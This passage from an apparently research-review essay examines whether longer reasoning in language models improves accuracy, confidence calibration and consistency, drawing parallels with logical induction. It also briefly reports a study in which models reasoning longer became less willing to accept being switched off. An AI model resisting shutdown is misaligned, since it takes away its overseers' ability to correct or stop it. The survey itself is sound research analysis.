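The smallest model's answers to the grade-school problems did become more varied, with their entropy rising from 0.23 to 2.79 as thinking grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. But this variety explains the later fall in accuracy better than the initial rise. The answer to a word problem can be almost any number, so a random answer is almost never right. If "Wait" had merely replaced some of the model's answers with random ones, accuracy would have dropped from 82.2% straight away. Instead it first rose by five points, so the model must have replaced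 wrong answers with right ones far more often than chance would allow.

Ghosal and colleagues also split about 16,000 tokens among several separate chains and took a vote. This raised the smallest model's accuracy on the grade-school problems by about 10 points over its normal thinking, whereas the single long chain lowered it by about 12. But a vote can raise accuracy without any single chain getting better, as the arithmetic of voting showed earlier.

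In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tracked individual answers from two open 32-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, at 32 thinking budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. They cut the thinking off when it reached the budget and added "Wait" if the model tried to stop sooner. On 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-32B got 28.2% right at 500 tokens, 53.8% at 8,000, 55.8% at 12,000 and 54.9% at 16,000. The final drop is about half a problem. On 198 graduate-level science questions, accuracy peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% at 16,000, a loss of about five questions.

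Zhou and colleagues then counted how often an answer flipped from wrong to right or from right to wrong between one budget and the next. Harmful flips outnumbered helpful ones from about 7,000 tokens onwards. They read 80 harmful flips and judged that in 54 the model had explicitly reconsidered and rejected a right answer. In 16 it had tried another valid method and made a mistake, and in 10 the reasoning had become repetitive and unfocused.

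The flip counts do not match the reported accuracies. Helpful flips minus harmful flips must equal the change in the number of right answers. Zhou and colleagues report 24 helpful flips and 79 harmful ones on AIME from 12,000 tokens to the end. They describe one deterministic run per problem, so these counts would mean a net loss of 55 right answers on 60 problems, while the accuracies imply a loss of about half an answer. The cases they read are some evidence that models abandon right answers, but the counts do not reliably show how often.

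### Questions designed to mislead

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence of harm in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. Their models stayed accurate on four standard sets of arithmetic problems when reasoning for longer. The researchers therefore built tasks to find conditions under which longer reasoning does harm, and ran them on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen.

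In the simplest task, the model must count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange along with one to five distractors. The answer is always two. The distractors are either numerical statements, such as probabilities, or fragments of Python code. In a second task, the model predicts a student's grade from details such as study time, sleep and stress. In a third, it solves zebra puzzles by combining clues to work out, for example, who has which job and lives in which house.

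Gema and colleagues varied the length of thinking in two ways. In one, they requested a budget, through the prompt or through the model's own settings. In the other, they left the length to the model, sampled five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. These are the results for the three models they discuss in most detail:

| Task | Longer requested budget | Longer response chosen by the model |
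|---|---|---|
| Counting, numerical distractors | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%; o3 was stable | Opus 4 fell similarly; R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors; o3 fell slightly |
| Counting, code distractors | Opus 4 fell to about 80%; o3 improved; R1 was stable | Opus 4 fell by less; R1 was stable; o3 was mixed |
| Grades, no examples | Opus 4 and R1 got worse; o3 showed no clear trend | Mostly flat or unclear |
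| Grades, with examples | Flat | Flat |
| Zebra puzzles | Opus 4 rose, fell and recovered; R1 fell; o3 showed no clear trend, except that it improved on the largest puzzles | All three fell |

The models' reasoning suggests how the distractors caused errors. A model would focus on the irrelevant details, consider the simple answer, and then return to the details. It seemed to be trying to use everything in the prompt. Familiar wording also misled the models. One variant opens like the birthday paradox, with a room full of people and the chance that two share a birthday, and then asks how many rooms there are. The models recognised the famous problem and began solving it. Adding more distractors to questions like this tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3, apparently because it made the famous problem harder to recognise.

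In the grades task, study time had the strongest correlation with actual grades, at 0.73, but as Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to study time and more to sleep and stress. A few examples of other students' grades largely corrected this. It isn't surprising that data helped where more thinking had not, because which habits go with good grades is an empirical question.

Gema and colleagues also asked models whether they would mind being switched off. With longer reasoning, the share of responses that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3. The question has no answer key, so neither change shows that thinking improved or harmed the model's beliefs.

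### Inferring hidden rules in games

Many of the tasks above have answers that follow from the prompt, but induction requires the solver to guess a general rule from a few examples. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied induction in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*. They showed models short records of play from versions of chess, poker, dice and blackjack and asked for the rules. Some rules were ordinary and others were invented, such as a chess piece that moves in a straight line and then one square diagonally. GPT-4o judged whether each proposed rule matched the real one.

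Most models got over 90% of the ordinary rules right. On invented rules, the four reasoning models (o3, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Grok-3-Mini) did worse than four models that answered without long reasoning. On one invented chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55–65%, while the reasoning models scored less than 25%. When Jin and colleagues read the failed reasoning chains, the most common error was forcing arithmetic onto things like card suits and chess pieces, which accounted for 40–61% of failures, depending on the game and model. Stopping too early or too late accounted for less than 8%.

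That last figure weakens the case that length was the problem. So does the design, which compares models that differ in size and training as well as in how long they think. R1 and QwQ had 32 billion parameters, many fewer than DeepSeek-V3. Jin and colleagues then gave the reasoning models a template for breaking down the task, worked examples without arithmetic and a limit of 1,000 tokens. With all three, the reasoning models beat the others in most games. They could evidently do the task by reasoning, but their usual way of reasoning was poorly suited to it.

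A record of 10 or 12 chess moves may also fit several rules, and then no amount of thinking can settle which is right. Part of the uncertainty in these games is therefore empirical.

### Compounding errors and the best length for a chain

The simplest explanation for a decline in accuracy with longer thinking is that every step is another chance to go wrong. If each step is right 99% of the time and the model never corrects a mistake, a 100-step chain is error-free only 37% of the time.

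Jin and colleagues offer a more detailed model, in which a belief moves towards or away from the truth with each step:

new error = (1 − γα) · old error − γ · noise.

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is how far the model shifts its belief, and α, between −1 and 1, is how well the question it generates bears on the problem. With γ = 0.5 and α = 1, each step halves the old error and adds some new noise. If α is instead −0.5, the questions are misleading, and each step multiplies the old error by 1.25.

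Jin and colleagues conclude that the expected squared error is U-shaped, with a single best number of steps. Accumulating noise isn't enough to produce this shape, because if every step is equally reliable, the error in this model moves in only one direction as steps are added, often down towards a floor. A U shape requires later steps to be less reliable than earlier ones, which could happen if, for example, the chain fills up with irrelevant text.

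Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, derive a best length in another way. They treat answering as a choice among N possible answers, and a chain of thought as a series of smaller choices. By their estimate, the error in choosing among m options grows in proportion to m^(2/d), where d measures how many independent directions the model's internal representation of the text varies in. If n equal steps lead to N answers, each step is a choice among N^(1/n) options, and the total error is proportional to

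n · N^(2/(nd)).

This is smallest at n = (2/d) · ln N. For an illustration, take 10,000 possible answers and d = 4:

| Steps | Options per step | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 15.8 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 25.2 |

Breaking the problem into five steps cuts the error to about an eighth of what it is for a direct answer. Going on to 20 steps doubles that error, because the choices are already easy and each further step mostly adds risk. (The number of options per step need not be whole, since several routes in a long chain can lead to the same answer.) The best length grows with the number of possible answers, but it shrinks as a model becomes more capable, because a better model represents more of the problem's structure, which raises d. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) uses a different argument but also finds that the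 best length depends on the task's difficulty and is shorter for more capable models.

The formula adds up the chances of error at every step, as if no later step could repair an earlier mistake. A model that checks its work could benefit from steps that the formula counts only as risks. Nadgir and colleagues tested their theory on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3, varying the prompt to get shorter or longer reasoning. Error was lowest at intermediate lengths on two sets of mathematics problems and on most of the AIME problems. The hardest AIME problems had no clear best length, and the researchers grouped the AIME problems to make the pattern clearest. They say these experiments do not definitively prove that a best length exists. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that performance also peaked at intermediate lengths across ten tasks in logic and in tracking changing states.

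### Harder questions draw longer chains

Much of the evidence for overthinking is a correlation between longer chains of thought and more errors. For example, *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that accuracy on AIME 2024 falls steadily with length across 960 chains from a small Nemotron model, and takes this to confirm that the extra computation is largely unproductive. But models write more on harder problems and also get more of those problems wrong, so difficulty could explain at least part of the correlation.

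Suppose a model solves an easy problem 85% of the time when it thinks for 2,000 tokens and 95% of the time when it thinks for 4,000. It solves a hard problem 20% of the time with 8,000 tokens and 40% of the time with 16,000. Doubling the thinking helps on both problems. But if all four cases are equally common, the model is right 90% of the time when it thinks for under 5,000 tokens and only 30% of the time when it thinks for longer.

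Models seem to think longer on harder problems. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) finds that five reasoning models produce longer chains on visual puzzles that take people longer, with modest rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. Difficulty also confounds a check by Zhou and colleagues, meant to show that overthinking occurs even when a model chooses its own length. R1-32B was right on 71.9% of problems when it used fewer than 4,000 tokens and on 44.7% when it used more than 12,000, but 78% of the chains longer than 8,000 tokens were for problems in the two hardest categories.

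Comparing several answers to the same question removes this confound. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) makes this comparison and still finds that shorter chains do better. On mathematics, picking the shortest chain for each question raised accuracy by 2.2 to 15.7 points over picking one at random, while picking the longest lowered it by 5.4 to 18.8 points. Gema and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, ranking five responses from shortest to longest, so difficulty cannot explain the declines they found.

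However, a chain may be long because it went wrong. A model that makes an early mistake in a zebra puzzle will eventually run into a contradiction and spend many tokens looking for the cause. Gema and colleagues found that the longest chains tested one hypothesis after another and second-guessed earlier deductions, often while trying to resolve contradictions. Stopping such a chain early would probably not have corrected the answer. When Gema and colleagues requested larger budgets for these puzzles, R1 got worse but several other models improved, which suggests that length itself didn't cause those other models' errors.

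A better method is to cut a single chain at several points and ask for an answer each time. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) uses such cuts on six models to separate wasted length from lost accuracy. If a chain of 10,000 tokens reaches its best accuracy of 80% after 4,000 tokens and ends at 70%, the wasted length is 60% of the tokens and the lost accuracy is 10 points. This measure can overstate the harm, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck. The final accuracy can never exceed that best measurement, so some loss will tend to appear even if further thinking does nothing. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) also distinguishes harmful overthinking from verbose reasoning, and examines whether shortening the reasoning is enough to prevent the harm.

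### Forced and chosen length

Appending "Wait" lets the experimenter set how long the model thinks, so the length doesn't depend on how difficult the question is. But the word is added after the model has finished, and in ordinary text, "wait" after a conclusion usually means that the writer has spotted a mistake. A model that has learned this has some reason to doubt its answer when it sees the word, even if the answer was right. Ghosal and colleagues sometimes repeated the word until a chain that had ended at a few hundred tokens ran to 16,000. A fall in accuracy under that treatment shows that the models are easy to unsettle, but not that they would overthink if left alone.

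Forced stopping can also distort results at short thinking lengths. A model that has to answer after 500 tokens may be halfway through a calculation, so part of the steep rise in Zhou and colleagues' results may come from letting the model finish that calculation.

Requested budgets fall in between, because the model still decides what to write and when to stop. The fruit-counting result for Claude Opus 4 is the strongest evidence of harm, because neither difficulty nor an inserted word can explain it. The question was the same each time, and the model almost always answered it correctly with little or no thinking. Its accuracy fell with larger requested budgets and also when it chose to write longer responses. The effect was limited to certain models and to deliberately misleading prompts.

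### The newest models

Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Results for newer models mainly show gains from thinking. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tests models as autonomous experimenters and scores the ranges they predict. GPT-6 Astra's score was 2.1 times better at its maximum reasoning effort than at its default, and the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with effort. But more effort did not help Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the Gemma and Muse models, and Qwen3.8 reasoned at length and still did poorly. Some of the gains may have come from better experiments, which gave the models better observations.

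Developers' own figures, collected in *Exstill* (2026), also show scores rising with effort. A higher effort setting raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, using about 2.5 times as many tokens. On its developer's own coding benchmark, GLM-5.3 rose from 31.4% to 34.5% with 50% more tokens. In ARC Prize's tests on the unfamiliar games described earlier, however, Astra did worse at low effort than with reasoning off.

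None of these tests repeats Gema and colleagues' counting questions, so Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 might still abandon a correct count after thinking longer. But the tests show that the general decline with longer thinking that Ghosal and colleagues found in small models is not typical of current frontier models on ordinary benchmarks at the settings their developers offer.

### What a fall in accuracy means for the comparison

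Logical induction's main guarantees concern the long run, and they don't imply that each further step of computation will improve every belief. Even a perfect logical inductor could have a good estimate today and a worse one tomorrow. A dip between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens is therefore no counterexample to the idea that models and logical inductors improve in a similar way. But because the theory is compatible with temporary declines, a rise over the same range would give the favourable view little support.

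The dip itself matters less than whether further thinking would reverse it. On the zebra puzzles, Opus 4's accuracy recovered at the largest budgets. With repeated "Wait" prompts, the small models' accuracy kept falling for as long as Ghosal and colleagues continued the experiment, so that decline is hard to describe as a temporary setback on the way to a better belief.

The counting questions raise another problem for the favourable view. A model that counts two fruits correctly without thinking has almost no logical uncertainty to remove, so on this view further thinking should be useless, not harmful. The harm shows that a chain of thought can introduce errors as well as derive consequences. The favourable view therefore needs to be limited to thinking whose steps are reliable and bear on the question. The errors would matter less if the model also became less confident as it made them,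 because readers could then tell from its stated probability to trust the answer less.

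## Whether confidence becomes better calibrated with more thinking

If longer thinking works out what a model's knowledge implies, an initially well-calibrated model should become more confident about as fast as it becomes more accurate. Its confidence should barely change on questions that thinking cannot settle. Critics of long chains of thought expect confidence to keep rising after accuracy has stopped improving. People who think logical induction and test-time compute are too different to compare would expect calibration to depend mainly on how developers trained the model. All three views are consistent with accuracy often improving with thinking, so they first differ in what they predict about calibration.

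### Confidence after accuracy stops rising

Mei and colleagues asked four reasoning models to answer five sets of questions and state their confidence. The models' stated confidence was usually above 85%, even when they were wrong, and their calibration was worst where their accuracy was lowest. Across the five sets, the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best calibrated of the four, and −1 for a Gemini model. A model would produce a correlation near −1 if its confidence were roughly the same on every set. If its confidence were always 90%, its calibration error would be 0.05 on a set where it got 85% right and 0.40 where it got 50% right.

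Calibration can improve just because accuracy does. Mei and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high levels of thinking. Averaged over the two models, more thinking improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points from low to high and calibration error fell by 5.5 points. If the models were overconfident throughout, their mean confidence must have risen by about 5 points, because the error would have fallen by the full 10.8 if confidence had stayed the same. It is sensible for confidence to rise less than accuracy in models that start out overconfident.

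On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly from low to high thinking effort, while calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose much more. SimpleQA mostly tests recall, so longer thinking could do little to improve accuracy. Across all the question sets, the models gave more answers at 90–95% confidence as they thought for longer, and a smaller share of those answers was right.

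Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of thinking. Because all these answers are wrong, the calibration error on them equals the model's mean confidence. It rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude between the low and high levels. They suggest that deeper reasoning reinforces a mistaken line of thought, but even a perfectly calibrated model would show such a rise. Suppose it answers 100 questions with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. After thinking for longer, it answers with 80% confidence and gets 80 right, including the original 60. It is perfectly calibrated both times, but its confidence has risen by 20 points on the 20 questions it got wrong twice. The SimpleQA result is better evidence of growing overconfidence because it includes right answers as well as wrong ones.

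Mei and colleagues also used extra computation to reassess the model's confidence. They gave the finished chain of thought to a fresh copy of the model, which could change the stated confidence but not the answer. When the copy was asked neutrally to reassess, average calibration error rose slightly. When it was asked to find flaws in the reasoning, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, most on SimpleQA, but Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its answers at 90–95% confidence nearly doubled.

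### Questions that thinking cannot settle

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) tested the widest range of budgets in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens on 300 sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The scientists who write these reports label many of their statements as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. The model saw each sentence without its label and had to predict the label.

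Accuracy rose from 41.7% without thinking to 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens, a gain of ten more sentences judged correctly. It then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and recovered to 41.7% at the maximum budget. On a second task, predicting how the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified the hazard of substances and exposures, accuracy dropped from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model began thinking, and was 62.2% at the maximum.

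To measure overconfidence, Lacombe and colleagues numbered the climate labels from 0 to 3 and compared the average prediction with the average true label. Gemini overstated the scientists' confidence by 6% without thinking and by 21.3% with a thinking budget of 384 tokens. On the cancer task, the overstatement grew from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens. They conclude that longer thinking consistently impairs calibration, but their clearest figures come from the bottom 2% of the range of budgets they tested.

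The climate experiment also uses "calibration" in a different sense from the other studies. Its labels record how confident scientists were in a statement about the climate, not how confident the model was in its own answer. A model that predicts "high" where the scientists wrote "medium" has misjudged their confidence, but it may have given its own answer a low probability. The experiment shows that some thinking raised the predicted labels, but not that it made the model's own probabilities less reliable.

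The uncertainty in this task is also largely empirical, because a label depends on the evidence behind a sentence and on how far experts agree, which the sentence alone seldom reveals. Web search helped far more than thinking. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 45.0% at its best thinking budget to 88.3%, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues infer that access to evidence matters more than reasoning on such questions. But the IPCC prints each label in brackets at the end of its sentence, and the reports are online, so a search could have returned the answer. They report no control for this. Their comparison shows that new information can settle what thinking could not, but not that the model used the search results to weigh the evidence.

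### Committing to an early answer or reconsidering it

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose a mechanism by which thinking could produce overconfidence. In their account, the model settles on a hypothesis in its first few tokens, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that hypothesis. The chain therefore accumulates support for it, and the model's confidence reflects how consistent the chain looks. Confidence then grows with length, although the first few tokens have already determined whether the answer is right. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that the model never abandons its first hypothesis.

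They tested the idea on 47 trap questions, for instance about a frog that climbs 3 metres up a wall each day and slips back 2 each night. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, answered each question under four prompts that asked for different amounts of reasoning, in three runs. They ran a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, only without reasoning. Of 1,368 responses in total, 574 were valid responses to the trap questions, with a usable answer and confidence. The small model's results were:

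| Requested reasoning | Accuracy | Mean confidence minus accuracy | Reported calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, with checks | 73.9% | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The last two columns can't both be right. Calibration error averages the size of the gap in each confidence bin, so it can't be smaller than the overall gap between mean confidence and accuracy. Without reasoning, the calibration error should therefore be at least 0.493. By both measures, the model was best calibrated when it reasoned most. Adding the gap to the accuracy gives a mean confidence of 95–99% in every condition, so the model was nearly certain however much it wrote. Hiremath and Hiremath claim no statistical significance and call for a larger replication. Their experiment provides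 almost no evidence that longer thinking increases overconfidence.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found evidence that reasoning models reconsider. They stopped each chain of thought at every tenth of its length and had the model give an answer and a confidence level. They used two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, on which accuracy stays fairly stable when thinking stops early. In most cases, the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as the chain progressed. Models without reasoning training generally showed no reliable trend, and some became less calibrated.

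Yoon and colleagues edited chains of thought from the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to find out which parts mattered. They removed one kind of content at a time and asked the model again for its answer and confidence.

| Chain given to the model | Calibration error, TriviaQA | Calibration error, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| Without reasoning about its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.187 |
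| Without hedges such as "I think" | 0.109 | 0.262 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.341 |
| No chain | 0.150 | 0.359 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking undid nearly all of the benefit. The edited chains contained only steps that supported the final answer, so the model's higher confidence was a sensible response to their content. A reader who saw only those steps would also have become more confident. The model's response to losing the hedges is harder to defend, because removing them left the arguments largely intact yet more than doubled calibration error on TriviaQA. Its stated confidence apparently depends partly on the tone of its own text. Without the hedges, the model was overconfident overall, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than before.

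Yoon and colleagues also lengthened the chains by adding "Wait" at the end, but this didn't reliably improve calibration. Longer chains seem to help when they include real reconsideration of the question, which adding "Wait" doesn't guarantee.

### Why the studies disagree

In their main comparison, Yoon and colleagues tested six reasoning models against ordinary versions of the same four underlying models on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 cases. Two of them, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, have identical figures throughout the main tables, probably by mistake, so there may be fewer than 36 separate comparisons.

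On NonambigQA, R1-Distill-Qwen answered fewer questions correctly than its non-reasoning counterpart (49.1% against 51.7%) but had a lower calibration error (0.195 against 0.297), so the improvement in calibration was not just a by-product of accuracy. On TriviaQA, the non-reasoning model put over 80% of its answers in two confidence bins, centred on 85% and 95%, while the reasoning model used more of the scale.

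| Study | What varied | Readout | Questions | Effect of more thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Reasoning or ordinary model; point along the chain | Stated confidence in ten bins | Factual recall and hard multiple choice | Mostly better calibration |
| Mei and colleagues | Low, medium or high thinking | Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | Five sets, from science to factual recall | Better on average, worse on SimpleQA |
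| Lacombe and colleagues | Budget of 0 to 24,576 tokens | Predicted expert label | Climate statements and cancer hazards | Labels too high at small budgets |
| Hiremath and Hiremath | Four prompts | Stated confidence, 0 to 1 | 47 trap questions | Unclear; best with most reasoning |

The two studies that measured stated confidence most carefully made different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues mainly compared models that deliberate with models that don't, while Mei and colleagues added thinking to models that already deliberated. Both results could hold if the first round of reconsidering improves calibration and later rounds mostly repeat the first.

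Question difficulty probably explains some of the disagreement too. R1-Distill-Qwen rarely stated a confidence below 55%. This does little harm on TriviaQA, where it answered 73% of questions correctly, but its calibration error was over four times as large on NonambigQA. A model that rarely states low confidence will look worst calibrated on the questions it knows least about, however thinking affects its calibration on others. All the models in these four studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current ones.

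### Training on right and wrong answers

The usual form of reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a model no incentive to report doubt. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, so an answer's expected score equals its chance of being right, whether the model states 10% confidence or 100%. Declining to answer also scores 0, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than declining.

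In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how this training affects stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. They tested it on questions of the same kind and on six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind | Calibration error | Brier score | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error | Brier score |
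|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong, plus Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

After right-or-wrong training, the model evidently came to state near-certainty about everything, and its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. On the same kind of question, calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but the Brier score was also 0.37, and 37% of the answers were wrong. On the other sets, both measures were 0.46, and 46% of the answers were wrong. A model that states 100% confidence every time gets exactly these figures. Accuracy on the other sets had hardly changed, so the rise in confidence made calibration worse there.

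Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, with its mean confidence rising from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They argue that overconfidence is built into this kind of training because the best solution puts all of the model's probability on a single right response. But their proof shows only that this solution is among the best. A model that spreads its probability over several right responses gets the same reward, so extreme confidence isn't needed to maximize it.

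### Adding a Brier term to the reward

Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier score from the usual reward. With y for the outcome and p for the stated confidence, as in the formula for the Brier score, the reward is

R = y − (p − y)².

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − p)², and a wrong one earns −p². If the answer has a chance q of being right, the expected reward is

q[1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)².

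The last term is zero when p = q, so honest reports still earn the highest average reward, as they do under the Brier score alone. That average is q², which increases with q, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% confidence earns 0.09 on average, while stating 100% earns −0.40. Both would earn 0.30 under the usual reward, which ignores stated confidence.

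The reward also needs the correctness term. With the Brier term alone, an honest report earns −q(1 − q), which is −0.25 for an answer with an even chance of being right and 0 for one that is certainly wrong. The model would therefore do best on a hard question by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The same problem returns, even with the correctness term, if the Brier score is replaced with the logarithmic score, another standard rule that rewards honest probabilities. An honest 50% answer then earns about 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

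A mathematics answer is either right or wrong, but Damani and colleagues note that a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain about it. The model is trained on many questions that it cannot tell apart, and the true chance that its answer is correct, q, is in effect the share of those questions that it gets right. The same reasoning justifies giving a 10% chance to each claim that a distant digit of pi is a 7.

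Training with this reward cut calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 on the same kind of question and lowered accuracy by about one point. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy. The error was still 0.21 on the six other datasets in the table, so the model had only partly learned to judge its chances of being right on unfamiliar questions.

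The same experiments help separate the effect of training from that of thinking. Damani and colleagues tested models with and without a written analysis of their own uncertainty, which took about 130 extra tokens. The analysis lowered calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34 in models trained with a right-or-wrong reward, and from 0.09 to 0.03 in models whose reward included the Brier term. Without the analysis, adding the Brier term to the reward lowered the error from 0.37 to 0.09, a larger drop than the analysis produced in either case. This fits the view that calibration depends mainly on training, at least for a 7-billion-parameter model and chains of thought of a few hundred tokens.

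Ma and colleagues later found that the Brier term can reduce accuracy. When they used it on Qwen3-8B, average calibration error over five sets of mathematics problems fell from 0.372 to 0.139, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition fell from 40.0% to 32.8%. Accuracy also fell on the 2025 AIME but rose on the three easier sets, so average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. They attribute the drop to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. In an overconfident model, changes that make right answers more likely also tend to raise confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. Damani and colleagues' derivation is compatible with this, because it describes the best possible outcome and not what happens during training.

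Ma and colleagues address this by rewarding the two parts of a response separately. They reward the reasoning for a right answer, and the stated confidence for being close to a target that combines the result of the current attempt with the share of right answers in eight attempts at the same question. This brought accuracy on the 2024 AIME back to 41.6%, with an average calibration error of 0.128 over the five sets.

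*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that when a model is trained to write its confidence as a number, it learns only from the values it actually produces. A model that almost never writes 30% gets little chance to learn when 30% would be right. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that even after training with a Brier term, stated values cluster on a few numbers, which right and wrong answers share. It proposes a readout that training can adjust directly, without sampling a number as text. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the stated number but uses confidence expressed about the reasoning as well as the answer.

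### What logical induction leads one to expect

Garrabrant and colleagues prove two calibration theorems for logical inductors. Both describe long-run calibration over an infinite sequence of decidable sentences, meaning sentences that the axioms either prove or refute. The stronger theorem also requires that the reasoner learn how its earlier guesses turned out before it makes many more.

These theorems don't cover most SimpleQA questions, which ask for facts that a model either learned or cannot deduce. Growing overconfidence on these questions still counts against a model's reasoning, because thinking that turns up nothing relevant doesn't justify more confidence. But it doesn't test the guarantees that the theorems give for logical inductors.

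Mathematics problems come closer, since their answers follow from what the question gives. But a model that answers a series of separate questions normally doesn't find out which answers were right, so the condition of the stronger theorem isn't met. Training with a Brier term does supply feedback, and calibration improves greatly. However, a logical inductor receives feedback as it computes, whereas the language model receives it during training and then answers with fixed weights. The improvement from training is therefore little evidence about whether thinking longer about one question makes the model's confidence better calibrated.

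A closer test would give the model a long series of mathematics problems and record its stated confidence at several thinking budgets. The model would be told whether its earlier answers were correct in one condition but not in the other. None of the studies above did this. If larger budgets improved calibration mainly when the model had this feedback, that would support the parallel with logical induction much more strongly than these experiments do.

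## Whether beliefs stay consistent and free of predictable drift during thinking

Checking calibration requires knowing the right answers. Researchers can detect inconsistency and predictable drift without them, because a bettor could profit from either fault whatever the answers turn out to be. Beliefs are inconsistent when the probabilities of related claims contradict each other, and they drift predictably when the bettor can tell which way the probability of a claim will move. Logical induction is also based on betting. A logical inductor is a sequence of probability assignments that no polynomial-time trader can exploit, where a trader is a strategy for buying and selling claims at the reasoner's own probabilities. Tests of consistency and drift are therefore closer to the theory's standard than tests of accuracy are.

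### Bets against inconsistent forecasts

Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to a claim and 50% to its negation. A bettor can sell the model a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, for $0.60, and a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is false, for $0.50. The bettor collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whether or not the claim is true, for a profit of $0.10.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to define a measure of inconsistency called the arbitrage metric. The paper treats the model's probabilities as the opening prices of an automated market maker, whose prices shift as the bettor trades. Moving the price of a claim from p₀ to p earns the bettor ln(p/p₀) dollars if the claim is true and ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) if it is false. The metric is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee.

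In the example, the bettor does best by moving the two prices to about 55.05% and 44.95%, which add up to 100%. If the claim is true, the profit is

ln(0.5505/0.60) + ln(0.5505/0.50) ≈ 0.010,

and it is the same if the claim is false. The guaranteed profit is one cent instead of ten because each trade moves the price against the bettor. Paleka and colleagues count any set of forecasts that would yield at least this much as a failure. The metric is stricter near certainty. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, as 60% and 50% do, but they guarantee the bettor almost six cents.

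They tested forecasters built on eight language models with questions about real events, 242 from prediction platforms and 1,000 that a model wrote from news articles. All the events happened after the models' training data ended. The researchers combined questions into logically related sets and asked about each question separately, so a model couldn't adjust one forecast to fit another. They used ten rules in all. The results for five of them, with failure rates for OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini, were:

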